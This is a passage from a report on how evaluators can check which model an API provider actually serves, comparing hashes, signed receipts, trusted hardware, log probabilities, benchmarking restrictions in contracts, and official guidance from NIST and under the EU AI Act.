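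Authors would also have to write and maintain the kit, and reviewers would have to check it. A harness could produce the provenance data automatically, but choosing good probes takes judgement. Probes that test only output format and refusals may not detect a five-point drop in accuracy on the paper's benchmark. The kit would be more informative if it included a sentinel set of the paper's own questions, with several saved answers to each.

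Providers can also recognise and pass published probes more easily. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some probes private and replacing them over time. If the public probes show no change but the private ones do, the provider may have adapted to the public set. Someone other than the paper's readers would have to hold the private probes, which adds work.

### What each technical remedy proves

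Providers could give evaluators stronger evidence than a name, but the available methods prove different things.

| Remedy | What it can show | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Two requests named a deployment with identical contents | That the host ran the deployment named |
| Signed receipt | The provider sent this answer under this model name, and nobody has edited the record | That the model name is true |
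| Trusted hardware | The answer came from weights and software with a particular hash | The hardware, its setup and anything outside the protected area |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The computation used weights with a particular hash | Any part of the service that the proof leaves out |
| Reproducible inference | Someone with the weights can generate the same answer again | Whoever holds the weights, if they are not public |
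| Behavioural test | The answers resemble earlier or reference answers | That the provider treats test requests like any others |

Identifying a model by a content hash, as Replicate does, solves the problem of the same name later referring to a different model. However, the hash doesn't appear in the text of the answer, so a customer can't calculate it from the response.

To issue a signed receipt, the provider would combine the request, answer, model name and time into one record and sign it with a private key. Anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. This would protect against evaluators inventing or editing answers. The signature would not prove that the model name is true, but it would make a false name easier to hold against the provider.

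Trusted hardware goes further by tying the signature to the system that produced the answer:

1. The provider loads the model and its software into a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment.
2. The hardware calculates a hash of what the provider loaded and signs a report that contains the hash and a public key.
3. The protected software signs each answer with the matching private key.
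4. The reader checks both signatures and compares the hash with the one published alongside the evaluation.

Attestation can work without revealing the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis consider it the best option for regulators, because a provider can't hide a change by making the new system behave like the old one. But it fails if the provider controls the whole attestation process, and it would need hardware and key management that AI services do not yet have at commercial scale. A router or safety filter outside the protected area could also change without affecting the attested hash.

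A strict hash would also change with every harmless software update. If providers reconfigure their services as often as OpenAI's fingerprints suggest, a reader might see dozens of valid hashes for one model. The provider would still have to explain which differences can affect results.

A provider can use zero-knowledge proofs to prove that it used a particular set of weights without revealing them, but researchers are still developing these methods for large models. Reproducible inference is closer to practical use. If rerunning a prompt reproduces a long answer token for token, that is strong evidence that the provider used the right model. A matching one-letter answer is weaker evidence because many models would give the same letter.

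A much smaller step would be for services to return more log probabilities. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, tested 182 model variants from six families. With one log probability per token and no control over the prompts, they could usually distinguish descendants of a known model from other models in the same family, with an AUC of 0.85 to 1.00. They could not identify which descendant the service was using. Log probabilities would help an evaluator notice a suspicious endpoint but would not prove which model it runs.

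### Contracts that restrict benchmarking

An evaluator may not have permission to publish the results. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

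An explicit ban and a clause about competitors carry different risks, although the Scorecard treats them alike. A university group that publishes scores is not obviously building a competing product, and companies such as Vals AI publish results for Anthropic's models. But in July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competitors, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. An evaluator who works for or is funded by a rival should get legal advice or written permission before starting.

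Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in good faith. To qualify, evaluators might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

### Why providers disclose so little

Providers have plausible reasons for some secrecy. Logprobs can help a competitor copy a model, and detailed descriptions of safety filters can help people evade them. Chauvin accepts the concern about copying for the most advanced models, but argues that providers could safely return logprobs for older models and those with public weights. He also asks providers to disclose every change to a model or its infrastructure.

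Announcing every change could also make it harder for readers to spot important notices among hundreds of routine ones. Abraham and Bucknall try to solve this by basing the requirement on the type of change. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation. A smaller but measurable shift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing, would require a dated log entry even if nobody had measured an effect. The log would be the most useful part for evaluators, who could compare its dates with the timestamps of their own tests.

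Providers would probably resist, since fixed thresholds add compliance work and reduce their freedom to update quickly. Their models might also pass the chosen tests while changing in other ways. The thresholds in the proposal are only examples, and nobody has shown that they would separate important changes from trivial ones.

Facchini examined the public terms and documentation of six companies in October 2026 and found no contract that guarantees a stable model or notice of changes. Notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

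### Official guidance

Governments have begun to publish advice on running evaluations, but none of it requires providers to disclose more. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The voluntary guide is meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, followed in July. It covers designing the protocol for an automated evaluation, writing the code, running the test, tracking results and debugging. Evaluators can follow such guidance in their own work, but only the provider can supply a record of what happened on its side of the API.

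European law leaves that gap open for now. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer high-risk AI systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime, including systems built on another company's model. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to that model. A company could therefore have a legal duty to monitor a system without any right to be told when the underlying model changes.
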